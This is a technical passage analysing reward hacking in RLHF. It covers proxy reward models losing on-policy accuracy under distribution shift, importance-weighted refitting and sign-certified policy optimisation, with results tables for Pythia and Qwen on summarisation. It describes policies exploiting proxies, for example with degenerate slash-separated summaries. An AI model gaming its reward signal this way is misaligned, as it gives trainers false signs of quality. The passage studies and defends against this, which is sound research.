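Ordinary training approaches $r^\circ$ as the dataset grows, so labelling more comparisons does not close the gap between the two losses. The policy updates use the scores of $r^\circ$, so they generally go in the wrong direction too. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data and training.

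This argument assumes the proxy is too limited to match the gold model. If the proxy could give each of the three responses its own score, it would rank every pair correctly, and a different weighting would not improve it. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model can have a low error on its training distribution and still produce a policy far worse than the best one available. They identify distribution shift as the main source of this mismatch.

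### Reweighting the old comparisons

Importance weighting, a standard statistical technique, adjusts how much each old pair counts so that the old pairs approximate a sample from the current policy, and people don't have to label new ones.

Under a policy $\pi$, the probability of obtaining a comparison with prompt $x$, winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ is proportional to

$$P(x)\,\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)$$

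Dividing this by the same expression for the starting policy gives the importance weight:

$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

The probability of the prompt and the probability of the annotator's choice both cancel. The loss on the current policy's pairs then equals a weighted loss on the old ones:

$$L_\pi(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big(w\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big)$$

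The method needs no new labels because an annotator's preference between two responses does not depend on which policy wrote them. Refitting the reward model requires no new responses either, since both policies can assign a probability to any existing text.

In the example, the weights are the ratios in the last column of the table. Pairs of medium and long responses make up 9% of the starting policy's draws, and a weight of 5 makes them count as 45%. Refitting with these weights makes the constant negative and raises accuracy on the later policy's pairs from 17% to 83%. But the refitted proxy scores the short response highest, so it would eventually push the policy past the medium response to the short one. The correction therefore has to be repeated as the policy moves.

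Developers must know the probability that the starting policy gave to each response in the dataset, so they can't use comparisons of unknown origin. The starting policy must also be able to produce everything the current policy produces. Language models formally meet this requirement because they give every possible text some probability. But if a response never appears in the dataset, reweighting the dataset cannot show how good it is.

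Ackermann and colleagues also prove a bound on the remaining error. If $W$ is the largest possible weight, $C$ the largest possible loss and $N$ the number of comparisons, the refitted proxy $\tilde r$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_\pi(\tilde r) - L_\pi(r^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}$$

The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how flexible the class of proxies is and shrinks as $N$ grows. With unlimited data, the right-hand side goes to zero, so the weighted fit approaches $r^*$.

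The bound is much less useful with a real dataset. With the 278,496 comparisons used in the experiments, the second term alone exceeds $C$, the largest possible loss, once $W$ passes about 194 at 95% confidence. A pair reaches that weight when each of its two responses has become only 14 times as likely as before.

### The training loop

In principle, the proxy should be refitted after every policy update. That would be far too expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues do it in rounds:

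1. They train the policy against the current proxy for 100,000 sampled responses, usually with PPO.
2. They compute the weights of the original comparisons under the new policy and refit the proxy.
3. They make the new policy the reference for the KL penalty.
4. They reset the optimiser and the value function, a network that predicts expected reward and that PPO uses to calculate advantages.

The first round uses an ordinary reward model, so three rounds include two refits. Step 3 is needed because a refit should make the proxy most accurate near the current policy rather than the starting one.

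More frequent refits gave worse results. Of the four intervals tested, which ranged from 10,000 to 100,000 samples, the longest gave the highest final gold score. This is probably because the value function is still inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples after a reset. Three rounds took 653 minutes on eight A100 processors, compared with 549 for standard PPO.

### Accuracy and true reward in a toy task

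Ackermann and colleagues first tried the method on a task simple enough to plot. Each response is a point in a square, and the true reward is a bumpy function of its two coordinates. The starting policy draws points from a normal distribution around the centre. The reward model is a neural network with one hidden layer of four units, too few to represent all the bumps.

With standard PPO, the proxy's on-policy accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away from the centre. The true reward rose at first and then declined. With the correction, refitting the proxy after 200,000 samples made it more accurate on the current policy's points, and the true reward began to rise again. After three rounds, the policy was close to optimal.

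The recovery in accuracy is good evidence for the distribution-shift account. The policy was the same immediately before and after the refit, so the refit must have caused the recovery. However, the task suits importance weighting unusually well, because the starting policy covers much of the square and the old data therefore contain many points near wherever the policy moves next.

### Results with language models

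The main language-model task was TL;DR, the summarisation of Reddit posts. The policies came from two families of openly available models, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. The table below gives gold win rates, all with Skywork-Reward as the gold model. It includes direct preference optimisation (DPO) as a baseline, which trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Task and policy | Starting policy | DPO | Standard training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
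|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

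The first row averages three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points for standard training and 1.7 for three rounds. The other rows come from single runs. Summarisation improved clearly at every size, and a rerun with GPT-4.1 Nano as both labeller and judge gave a similar gain, from 57.0% to 70.4%. The chatbot gains of about three points are too small to mean much without repeated runs.

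A weak baseline probably inflates the 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B, since standard training did worse with this model than with the smaller Pythia model. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the KL penalty for it. With a tuned penalty, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues later reached 68.5% on the same task and model size without any correction (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

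More rounds helped the 1-billion-parameter model, but less each time. In a single run, the win rate was 68.6% after two rounds, 71.7% after three, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. Ono and colleagues later reran the correction with a different training algorithm. It raised the win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%, or to 62.3% when combined with their own method, sign certification.

Another baseline refits the proxy on labelled pairs of the current policy's responses. It samples ten responses to a prompt, groups them by meaning, and labels a response from the largest group as better than one from another group. It reached 57.1% on TL;DR with Pythia 1B, below standard training, although results varied widely between seeds. Fresh responses may therefore help little if their labels are unreliable.

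Ackermann and colleagues report on-policy accuracy only for the toy task. For the language models, their appendix plots gold scores and the value function's error during training, but not accuracy or Bradley-Terry loss. The gold scores of the corrected and standard runs match until the first refit at 100,000 samples, after which the corrected run improves sharply while the standard run stagnates. The timing is consistent with a recovery in accuracy, but the KL reference and the value function change at the same time.

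### How much the corrected proxy contributes

Ackermann and colleagues applied two of these changes separately to Pythia 1B on TL;DR, keeping the original proxy. Each result comes from one run.

| Training | Gold win rate | Mean gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| Value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| KL reference moved | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% | −7.56 |
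| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained, or about two-thirds. The refitted proxy explains at most part of the other 4.2 points. Some of them may come from combining the moved reference with the reset, since no run did this while keeping the original proxy. A gap of 4.2 points between single runs is also fairly weak evidence, given the variation between seeds.

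Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the KL reference matters by itself. They never refitted the proxy, but trained for longer with a tuned KL penalty and updated the reference at regular intervals. The win rate on TL;DR rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B and from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B. Qwen 2.5 1.5B did not benefit, going from 82.5% to 82.0%. The training setups differ too much to rank this method against the corrected proxy, but the Pythia results show that a large gain is possible without correcting the proxy.

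Moving the reference also loosens the restraint on the policy, so a weaker penalty might seem to explain the gain. If every round reached its exact optimum with the same proxy, three rounds would produce the policy

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{3r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A single round with a penalty of $\beta/3$ would produce the same result. In the 2026 experiments, however, neither a weaker penalty nor one that weakened from round to round performed as well as moving the reference. In the 2025 experiments, a weaker penalty improved standard PPO, but it still performed worse than the full method. The path training takes must therefore matter as well as the optimum.

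### Nearly equal weights

The language-model experiments did not use the importance weights from the derivation. Multiplying probability ratios over dozens of words produces extreme values, so a few pairs can dominate the fit. If the logarithms of the ratios follow a normal distribution, a policy with a KL divergence of $K$ from the starting policy reduces $N$ comparisons to an effective sample of about $N e^{-4K}$. For 278,496 comparisons, that is 93 at a divergence of 2 and fewer than two at 3. The policies in these experiments reached divergences in the tens.

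Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights, replacing $w$ with

$$\tilde w = \left(\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}$$

The fraction cannot exceed 10, so no pair's weight can rise above $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. If the current policy makes a pair a billion times less likely, its weight falls only to 0.98. In the example with three lengths, the weights of 0.11, 0.56 and 5 would all become 1.00 after rounding to two decimals, and the refitted proxy would still score longer responses higher.

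The refits therefore minimised almost the same loss as the original training. The guarantee that the proxy approaches $r^*$ requires the full weights, so it does not apply to these runs. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that flattening the weights introduces bias, which they accept to get more stable estimates.

They also tested larger exponents, without the mixture in the denominator. After two rounds, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for standard PPO. At 0.03, a pair whose log-ratio is 100 higher than another's counts 20 times as much, compared with 1.1 times at 0.001. The win rate does not trend upward as the correction gets stronger.

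Refitting could help even if the weights have no effect. Two proxies trained on the same comparisons can make different errors, for example because training is partly random. If each round reached its exact optimum, three rounds with proxies $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ would produce a policy proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{(r_1+r_2+r_3)/\beta}$. This policy would in effect optimise the average of the three proxies, which is harder to exploit than any one of them if their errors differ. Repeating the run with equal weights and nothing else changed would test this explanation, but Ackermann and colleagues do not report such a run.

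## Sign-certified policy optimisation: both measurements tracked through training

Ackermann and colleagues did not report whether their refitted proxies ranked their language models' responses more accurately. In April 2026, Ono and colleagues published training runs in which they tracked both gold win rate and on-policy accuracy, along with KL divergence. Their method, sign-certified policy optimisation, changes how strongly the policy learns from each response while leaving the proxy unchanged. The strength depends on how easily the sign of the response's advantage could be wrong.

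### Why the sign matters

An advantage-sign error occurs when a response's proxy and gold advantages have opposite signs. The update then reinforces a response worse than the policy's average or suppresses one that is better. Ono and colleagues assume that such errors often cause reward hacking.

The covariance identity supports this focus on signs. The covariance of proxy and gold scores is the average, over the policy's responses, of the proxy advantage times the gold advantage. If every proxy advantage has the right sign, none of these products is negative, so in this idealised setting a little more optimisation cannot lower the mean gold score. Errors in the size of the advantages can still slow its improvement.

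In a group of two responses, the advantage signs are right exactly when the proxy ranks the pair correctly. In larger groups, they also depend on the group's average. For example, if four responses have gold scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and proxy scores of 1, 2, 3 and 30, the proxy ranks every pair correctly, but the third response has a gold advantage of +0.5 and a proxy advantage of −6.

Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, studied a related problem in mathematics training, where one high reward in a small group can shift the average and flip other responses' signs. Subtracting the group's median instead of its mean raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 78.9% to 83.5% with two responses per prompt, but required generating one extra response. Kim also found direct evidence that sign errors can cause harm by deliberately flipping signs in groups of eight. Final accuracy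 fell steadily as the share of flipped signs grew, and a 5% flip rate reduced it by about 4%.

Responses near the group's average are the easiest to flip. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for the case where independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ affect the scores of $G$ responses. If a response's true advantage is $a$, its observed advantage has the correct sign with probability

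$$\Phi\left(\frac{|a|}{\sigma\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In a group of eight, this is 86% when the true advantage is as large as $\sigma$ and 54% when it is a tenth as large.

Random sign errors may do little damage, though. If a random share $f$ of the signs is wrong, the average update keeps its direction but is multiplied by $1-2f$. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes runs in which an 8-billion-parameter model received inverted rewards for some groups, which reversed every advantage in those groups. The model's best score on a set of science questions stayed close to that of a run with clean rewards, but each setting was run only once.

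In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how inaccurate an automatic checker can be before training stops helping, when answers are either right or wrong. Let $p$ be the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer and $q$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Their model predicts that training improves the policy if $p > q$, gives it no direction if $p = q$, and makes it worse if $p < q$. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python programming showed the same boundary.

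That boundary corresponds to 50% accuracy. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the checker ranks them correctly with probability $p(1-q)$ and incorrectly with probability $q(1-p)$, and the difference is $p-q$. With graded scores, 50% is a less reliable boundary, because the size of the errors matters too. A learned proxy also tends to consistently overrate certain kinds of response, so its errors don't cancel as random ones do.

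### The certified radius

A reward model first turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called features, and then computes the score from a weighted sum of them. The Pythia 1B proxy has 2,048 features. If $h_j$ is the feature vector of response $j$, its score is $w^\top h_j + b$. Subtracting the group's average score removes the constant $b$ and leaves the advantage

$$A_j = w^\top(h_j - \bar h)$$

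where $\bar h$ is the group's mean feature vector.

Suppose the weights are slightly wrong and should have been $w + \delta$. The advantage would change by $\delta^\top(h_j - \bar h)$. For a $\delta$ of a given length, the change is largest when $\delta$ points along $h_j - \bar h$ or directly against it, and it then equals the length of $\delta$ times the distance $\|h_j - \bar h\|$. The shortest $\delta$ that can bring the advantage to zero therefore has length

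$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}$$

Ono and colleagues call this the certified sign-preservation radius. No smaller change to $w$ can flip the sign.

If the error in $w$ can be as long as $\epsilon$, the worst case takes $\epsilon\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$ off the size of the advantage. This is the same as multiplying the advantage by a weight:

$$\tilde A_j = \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\right) A_j$$

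The policy update uses $\tilde A_j$ in place of $A_j$. The value of $\epsilon$ comes from the current batch. For example, a threshold of 0.4 sets $\epsilon$ at the 40th percentile of the radii.

In an example with two features and four responses, the proxy's weights are (1, 0), so the second feature does not affect its score. The gold model's weights are (1, 0.5).

| Response | $h_j - \bar h$ | Proxy advantage | Distance | Radius | Weight at $\epsilon = 0.35$ | Weighted advantage | Gold advantage |
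|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | (4, 3) | +4 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.56 | +2.25 | +5.5 |
| K | (5, −12) | +5 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.09 | +0.45 | −1 |
| L | (−8, 6) | −8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.56 | −4.50 | −5 |
| M | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3.16 | 0.32 | −0.11 | +0.11 | +0.5 |

The gold weights are 0.5 away from the proxy's, so J and L are certain to have the right sign. K and M have smaller radii, and both have the wrong sign. The unmodified update would reinforce K more than any other response, while the weighted update would barely reinforce it.

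A small radius means that the sign of the proxy's advantage is fragile, but the sign may still be correct. If the gold model's second weight were −0.5, K would be the best of the four, with a gold advantage of +11, and the method would suppress it just as strongly.

M has a negative weight because its radius is smaller than $\epsilon$, so the update moves it against the direction the proxy indicates. Ono and colleagues describe their method as down-weighting, but a threshold of 0.4 reverses the update for about 40% of the responses in a batch. The reversal helps with M here, but the derivation doesn't show that the opposite sign is more likely to be correct.

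The guarantee covers only errors in the final weights. A similar radius for small changes to all of the proxy's parameters can never be larger than $\Delta_j$, so $\Delta_j$ may overstate how robust a sign is. To test whether $\Delta_j$ is still informative, Ono and colleagues sampled eight responses from the starting policy for each of 500 TL;DR prompts. Signs with larger radii stayed the same more often when the researchers added noise to the whole proxy (rank correlation 0.72) or to its input (0.67).

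Signs with larger radii also agreed with the gold model more often. This is the more important result, because a stable sign can still be wrong. But the responses came from the starting policy, where the proxy is most reliable, so the test doesn't show how well the radius works after training has changed the policy.

### The Pythia 1B run

The clearest results come from Pythia 1B on TL;DR, with a proxy of the same size and Skywork-Reward as the gold model. Ono and colleagues trained the proxy on about 116,000 preference pairs, one per prompt. They then trained the policy for 2,000 steps, with eight responses per prompt and a KL penalty of 0.01. The unmodified method is Dr.GRPO, which uses plain group advantages. They repeated the whole pipeline, including the starting policy, the preference data and the proxy, with three random seeds.

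Under Dr.GRPO, on-policy accuracy fell towards 50% as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the advantage-sign error rate grew. The proxy score kept rising throughout, but the gold score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed. With certification, accuracy stayed near 60% and the gold score did not collapse.

| | Dr.GRPO | Sign-certified |
|---|---|---|
| Best gold win rate during training | 55.8% ± 2.0 | 62.1% ± 0.7 |
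| Final gold win rate | 21.0% ± 5.4 | 60.0% ± 2.0 |
| On-policy accuracy, averaged over training | 52.9% | 62.8% |

An average of 52.9% means that the proxy was close to guessing for much of the Dr.GRPO run.

In one printed example, the Dr.GRPO policy was asked to summarise a teenager's post about letting a girl down gently. It produced fragments separated by slashes, beginning "talks/ possible dates/ feelings for girl/ situation changed", which the gold model scored at −8.56. The certified policy's summary scored −1.31 and is mostly coherent, but it also opens with a slash and ends with "Help!", so certification may have limited these habits without removing them.

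### What on-policy accuracy adds

A developer who saw only the final win rate of 21.0% could easily conclude that the policy had hardly learned anything, since Ackermann and colleagues' starting policy of the same size had a win rate of 17.8% on this task with the same gold model. The developer might then train for longer or raise the learning rate, and either could make matters worse.

The full win-rate curve rules out that reading, because it shows the policy improving to 55.8% and then getting worse. But it doesn't show why, since unstable updates could produce a similar curve even if the proxy ranked every response correctly. On-policy accuracy near 50% suggests that the reward signal is the problem, and that the policy needs a better proxy or has to stay among responses the current one can judge.

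Accuracy also helps to explain how certification works. Both runs use the same kind of proxy and keep it fixed during training, so the proxy does not get better at judging a given response. Instead, the certified policy produces responses that the proxy ranks more accurately. Ono and colleagues found this even when they compared the two runs at equal KL divergence, so the certified policy must have moved in a different direction, not just a shorter distance.

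The win rate fell 35 points while accuracy was falling towards 50%, a steeper loss of quality than the accuracy figures alone would have predicted. In the model of Rad and colleagues, a policy trained at 50% accuracy drifts without getting systematically worse. Quality probably fell so steeply because the misranked pairs had larger score differences than the correctly ranked ones.

Hacking may also cause some of the fall in accuracy. Once most of a policy's responses are bad in much the same way, their gold scores may be close together, which would make them harder for any proxy to rank. Measuring the gold-score differences within each group alongside accuracy would help to show how much of the fall has this cause.

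### Comparison with other methods

Ono and colleagues compare certification with several other defences against reward hacking. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation trains three proxies and lowers the reward where they disagree. AdvPO uses a single proxy and subtracts a penalty for its estimated uncertainty. Behaviour-supported policy optimisation keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text in the proxy's training data.

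Dai, Chen and colleagues introduced the last of these in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). Their reward model has a second output that predicts which token (a word or part of a word) would come next in the preference data. If the policy chooses a token to which this output assigns almost no probability, the algorithm gives that choice the lowest possible value. It leaves the values of other choices unchanged as long as the policy avoids such tokens.

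To justify this, Dai and colleagues paired responses generated during training with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs when the response generated during training contained only supported tokens, and on 58.10% when it did not. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on. This is more evidence that accuracy falls because the policy moves to text the proxy has not learned to judge. However, this measure differs from on-policy accuracy because only one response in each pair comes from the trained policy.

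These are the final gold win rates for Pythia 1B on TL;DR:

| Method | Final gold win rate |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty-weighted optimisation | 6.1% ± 3.6 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% ± 5.4 |
| Behaviour-supported optimisation | 40.4% ± 1.2 |
| AdvPO | 47.0% ± 2.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 49.2% |
| Weighting by advantage size only | 54.3% ± 2.5 |
| Sign certification | 60.0% ± 2.0 |

The three proxies in the first row had only 410 million parameters each, but three 1-billion-parameter proxies did no better, with a win rate of 5.9%.

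The second row from the bottom shows a simplified version of certification that ignores the distance $\|h_j - \bar h\|$ and subtracts the same amount from the size of every advantage. It gains 33 points over Dr.GRPO, compared with 39 for full certification. In the full method, too, the responses with the smallest weights were mainly those with small advantages, and their distances from the group's mean were similar to those of other responses.

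The mechanism is different in the paper's toy example, which has eight possible responses. The two that exploit the proxy have the largest advantages, and the method catches them because their features are unusual. In the language-model runs, most of the benefit seems to come from treating responses with near-zero advantages differently. Feature distance still adds about 6 points, which is more than variation between seeds would easily explain.

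Certification had the highest win rate in most settings tested, but Qwen 2.5 1.5B on TL;DR was an exception. Behaviour-supported optimisation reached 78.3% there, compared with 66.0% for certification and 66.9% for Dr.GRPO. The Qwen proxy's accuracy averaged 65.8% even under Dr.GRPO, so there were fewer sign errors to correct. That may explain why certification did not raise the win rate, but not why behaviour-supported optimisation did so much better.

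Ono and colleagues wrote their own versions of behaviour-supported optimisation and AdvPO because they found no public code for either. A weak reimplementation could explain some of certification's lead on Pythia, but it would make the Qwen result more impressive. They also tuned every method using the gold model's evaluations, but the ranking on Pythia stayed the same when other models evaluated the responses.

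On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, Dr.GRPO ended below the policy it started from. For example, one prompt asks for the seven most iconic locations in Colorado. The Dr.GRPO policy lists several places, including "Colorado" itself, then explains at length why they are iconic, and receives a gold score of −9.06. The certified policy gives a plain numbered list and scores 8.56, even though it includes Denver and Colorado Springs as single "locations".

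The advantage of certification shrinks with larger models. With a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy, a 1-billion-parameter proxy and GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold model, the win rate rose from 46.4% to 87.3% under Dr.GRPO and to 89.0% with certification. Each figure comes from one run, so the difference is weak evidence that certification helps. The win rate rose in both runs, so a small proxy doesn't always lead to collapse.

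Certification adds little computation because the proxy already computes the features when it scores a response. A training step for Pythia 1B took about 7.5 seconds with or without certification, compared with 9.9 seconds for behaviour-supported optimisation and 10.9 seconds for AdvPO.

Dr.GRPO's result on Pythia 1B is unusually poor. Ackermann and colleagues' standard PPO runs used the same model family and size, task and gold model, and reached 62.9%, higher than the certified policy's 60.0%. However, their training algorithm was different, and their proxy was trained on more than twice as many comparisons. Certification greatly improved a run that was failing badly, but these results don't show that it beats a well-tuned standard pipeline with more data.

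### Stronger penalties, early stopping and retraining

Ono and colleagues tested KL penalties as an alternative to certification, running Dr.GRPO with coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. No setting matched the peak gold score of the certified run. A coefficient of 0.001 was too weak to prevent reward hacking. Larger coefficients kept the policy closer to its starting point but also held back useful changes, whereas certification weakens only the updates that depend on fragile verdicts.

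Stopping the Dr.GRPO runs at their peak win rate of 55.8% would have closed nearly 35 of the 39 points separating the final policies. When each method is compared at its peak, the gap is 6.3 points. However, finding the peak requires repeated checks with the gold model, while the certified runs ended within about 2 points of their peak without such checks.

Proxy size may affect how soon the decline begins. The 1-billion- and 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia proxies started with similar on-policy accuracy, but the smaller one's accuracy fell much faster. Ono and colleagues say this confirms that small proxies fail sooner, which would explain why certification helps small proxies most. But the larger proxy was also paired with a larger policy and a different gold model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of proxy size.

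Certification can also be combined with the off-policy correction, since certification changes the policy update and the correction changes the proxy. The combination's win rate was 62.3%, only 2.3 points above certification alone, and this comes from a single seed, so it is unclear whether refitting the proxy added anything.

### Errors that certification misses

Ono and colleagues acknowledge that their method targets errors in sign, not magnitude. Suppose three responses have gold advantages of +1, +9 and −10, while the proxy gives them +9, +1 and −10. Every sign is right, but training reinforces the mediocre first response nine times as strongly as the excellent second one. If the two are equally far from the group's mean, certification increases this ratio because it subtracts the same amount from both advantages.

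The worst case is also stricter than necessary because the method assumes a separate error in $w$ for each response, although the proxy has only one set of weights. In the example with four responses, the error that most reduces K's advantage would increase J's, yet the method reduces both. A single shared error would be more realistic, but it would make the responses' weights depend on each other and require solving a joint optimisation problem for each group.

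Some sign errors also have a large radius. If the proxy's features don't encode whether a summary contains an invented fact, no small change to the final weights will make the proxy penalise the invention. The summary can then have a large positive advantage that looks robust, and training will continue to reinforce it.

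## The threshold sweep: higher accuracy with a lower win rate, and the reverse

Sign certification raised both on-policy accuracy and the gold win rate for Pythia 1B. In an appendix, Ono and colleagues report both measures for 56 combinations of model, preference data and certification strength on TL;DR, and the two often move in different directions.

The sweep covers Pythia 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Ono and colleagues trained the proxies on 1, 5, 10 or 20 preference pairs per prompt, for totals between 116,000 and 2.3 million pairs. For each amount of data, they ran certification at six thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5, along with unmodified Dr.GRPO. A higher threshold means a stronger correction.

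Each cell below gives the accuracy averaged over training, followed by the win rate at the end, both in per cent.

| Policy | Pairs per prompt | Unmodified | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1 | 52.9 / 21.0 | 62.8 / 60.0 | 64.6 / 53.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 58.3 / 63.3 | 64.8 / 66.4 | 65.2 / 49.6 |
| Pythia 1B | 10 | 57.3 / 55.3 | 64.9 / 77.9 | 65.3 / 67.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 20 | 59.8 / 64.1 | 69.2 / 43.0 | 67.2 / 49.2 |
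| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1 | 65.8 / 66.9 | 71.0 / 60.1 | 71.7 / 53.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5 | 66.9 / 94.5 | 70.5 / 94.3 | 73.3 / 90.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 10 | 68.2 / 94.3 | 71.1 / 90.4 | 75.9 / 91.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 20 | 69.5 / 95.3 | 72.0 / 96.9 | 74.3 / 94.9 |

The rows with one pair per prompt average three random seeds. All the others come from single runs.

### Where the two numbers agree and disagree

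With 10 pairs per prompt, a threshold of 0.4 raised Pythia's accuracy from 57.3% to 64.9% and its win rate from 55.3% to 77.9%. With 20 pairs, the same threshold raised accuracy even more, from 59.8% to 69.2%, but lowered the win rate from 64.1% to 43.0%.

Qwen with one pair per prompt shows the conflict most clearly. Each increase in the threshold raised accuracy and lowered the win rate. At a threshold of 0.5, accuracy had risen from 65.8% to 71.7% and the win rate had fallen from 66.9% to 53.6%.

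The win rate can also change a lot while accuracy hardly changes. When the data for unmodified Qwen training grew from one pair per prompt to five, the win rate rose from 66.9% to 94.5%, but accuracy rose only 1.1 points.

We can check for an overall pattern by ranking the seven settings in each row by accuracy and by win rate. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means they are opposite.

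| Pairs per prompt | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.50 | −0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −1.00 | −0.29 | −0.50 | −0.02 |

With only seven settings, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. Only the two rows with one pair per prompt have significant correlations, and these have opposite signs. The most accurate setting does not have the highest win rate in any of the eight rows, and it has the lowest in four.

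Runs with almost the same accuracy can also have very different win rates. Four Pythia runs had average accuracies between 64.8% and 65.3%, but final win rates of 49.6%, 66.4%, 67.4% and 77.9%. In earlier work, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) similarly reports only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones did.

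Accuracy varies much more regularly with the threshold. Certified runs had higher accuracy than the unmodified run in 45 of 48 cases. The exceptions are Pythia with five pairs at a threshold of 0.1, and Qwen with 20 pairs at 0.1 and 0.2.

### Noise and averaging

Ono and colleagues evaluated on 512 prompts, so the standard error is about 2.2 points for a win rate near 50% and about 1 point for one near 95%. Differences between training runs are often larger. For Pythia with one pair per prompt, the standard deviation across seeds reached 9 points at a threshold of 0.3. Changing the group size also lowered the win rate at a threshold of 0.4, from 60.0% with eight responses to 54.7% with four and 57.4% with sixteen.

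The 13-point fall for Qwen is solid because it is averaged over three seeds, with standard deviations of about 3 points without certification and 1 point at a threshold of 0.5. The 21-point fall for Pythia with 20 pairs is less certain. All six certified runs had lower win rates than the unmodified run, between 43.0% and 56.1%, but there was only one unmodified run, and its win rate may have been high by chance.

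The two measurements also cover different periods, because accuracy is averaged over the whole run and the win rate is measured only at the end. A proxy that ranks 75% of pairs correctly for the first 1,500 steps and 50% for the last 500 averages 69%. That is higher than a proxy that stays at 65% throughout, even though the policy trained on the first proxy may have collapsed by the end.

### Stronger corrections slow learning

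Ono and colleagues attribute the lower win rates at high thresholds to a trade-off between exploration and reliability. A cautious policy stays among responses that the proxy can score reliably, but it may not move far enough to find much better ones.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Responses' distances from their group's mean vary fairly little, so suppose they are all equal. Certification then subtracts the same amount $c$ from the size of every advantage $A$, where $c$ is the quantile of the advantage sizes set by the threshold. With $\tilde A$ as the weighted advantage, the update pushes up the proxy score at this fraction of its original rate:

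$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(A\tilde A)}{\mathbb{E}\,(A^2)} = 1 - c\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|A|}{\mathbb{E}\,(A^2)}$$

If the advantages follow a normal distribution, the fraction is 90% at a threshold of 0.1, 58% at 0.4 and 46% at 0.5. The gold score slows by the same proportion if the proxy is equally reliable for large and small advantages. The KL penalty doesn't shrink, so at a threshold of 0.5 it is more than twice as strong relative to the reward.

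This fits the Qwen runs with one pair per prompt. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.5, their win rates were 66.0%, 65.1%, 64.1%, 63.7%, 60.1% and 53.6%, a slow decline that steepened towards the end. The starting policy's win rate was 27.3%, so the run at 0.5 still improved about two-thirds as much as unmodified training did. Qwen also had only 500 training steps to Pythia's 2,000, which left less time to make up for weaker updates. Ono and colleagues' main Qwen result, 66.0%, comes from the weakest correction they tried.

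In the extreme case, a policy that did not change during training would keep its win rate of 27.3%. The proxy's accuracy on that policy's responses would probably be high, because the proxy learned from similar responses.

The caution was necessary for Pythia with one pair per prompt, because the proxy's accuracy under unmodified training was close to chance. Even in this setting, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 increased accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered the win rate by 6.6 points.

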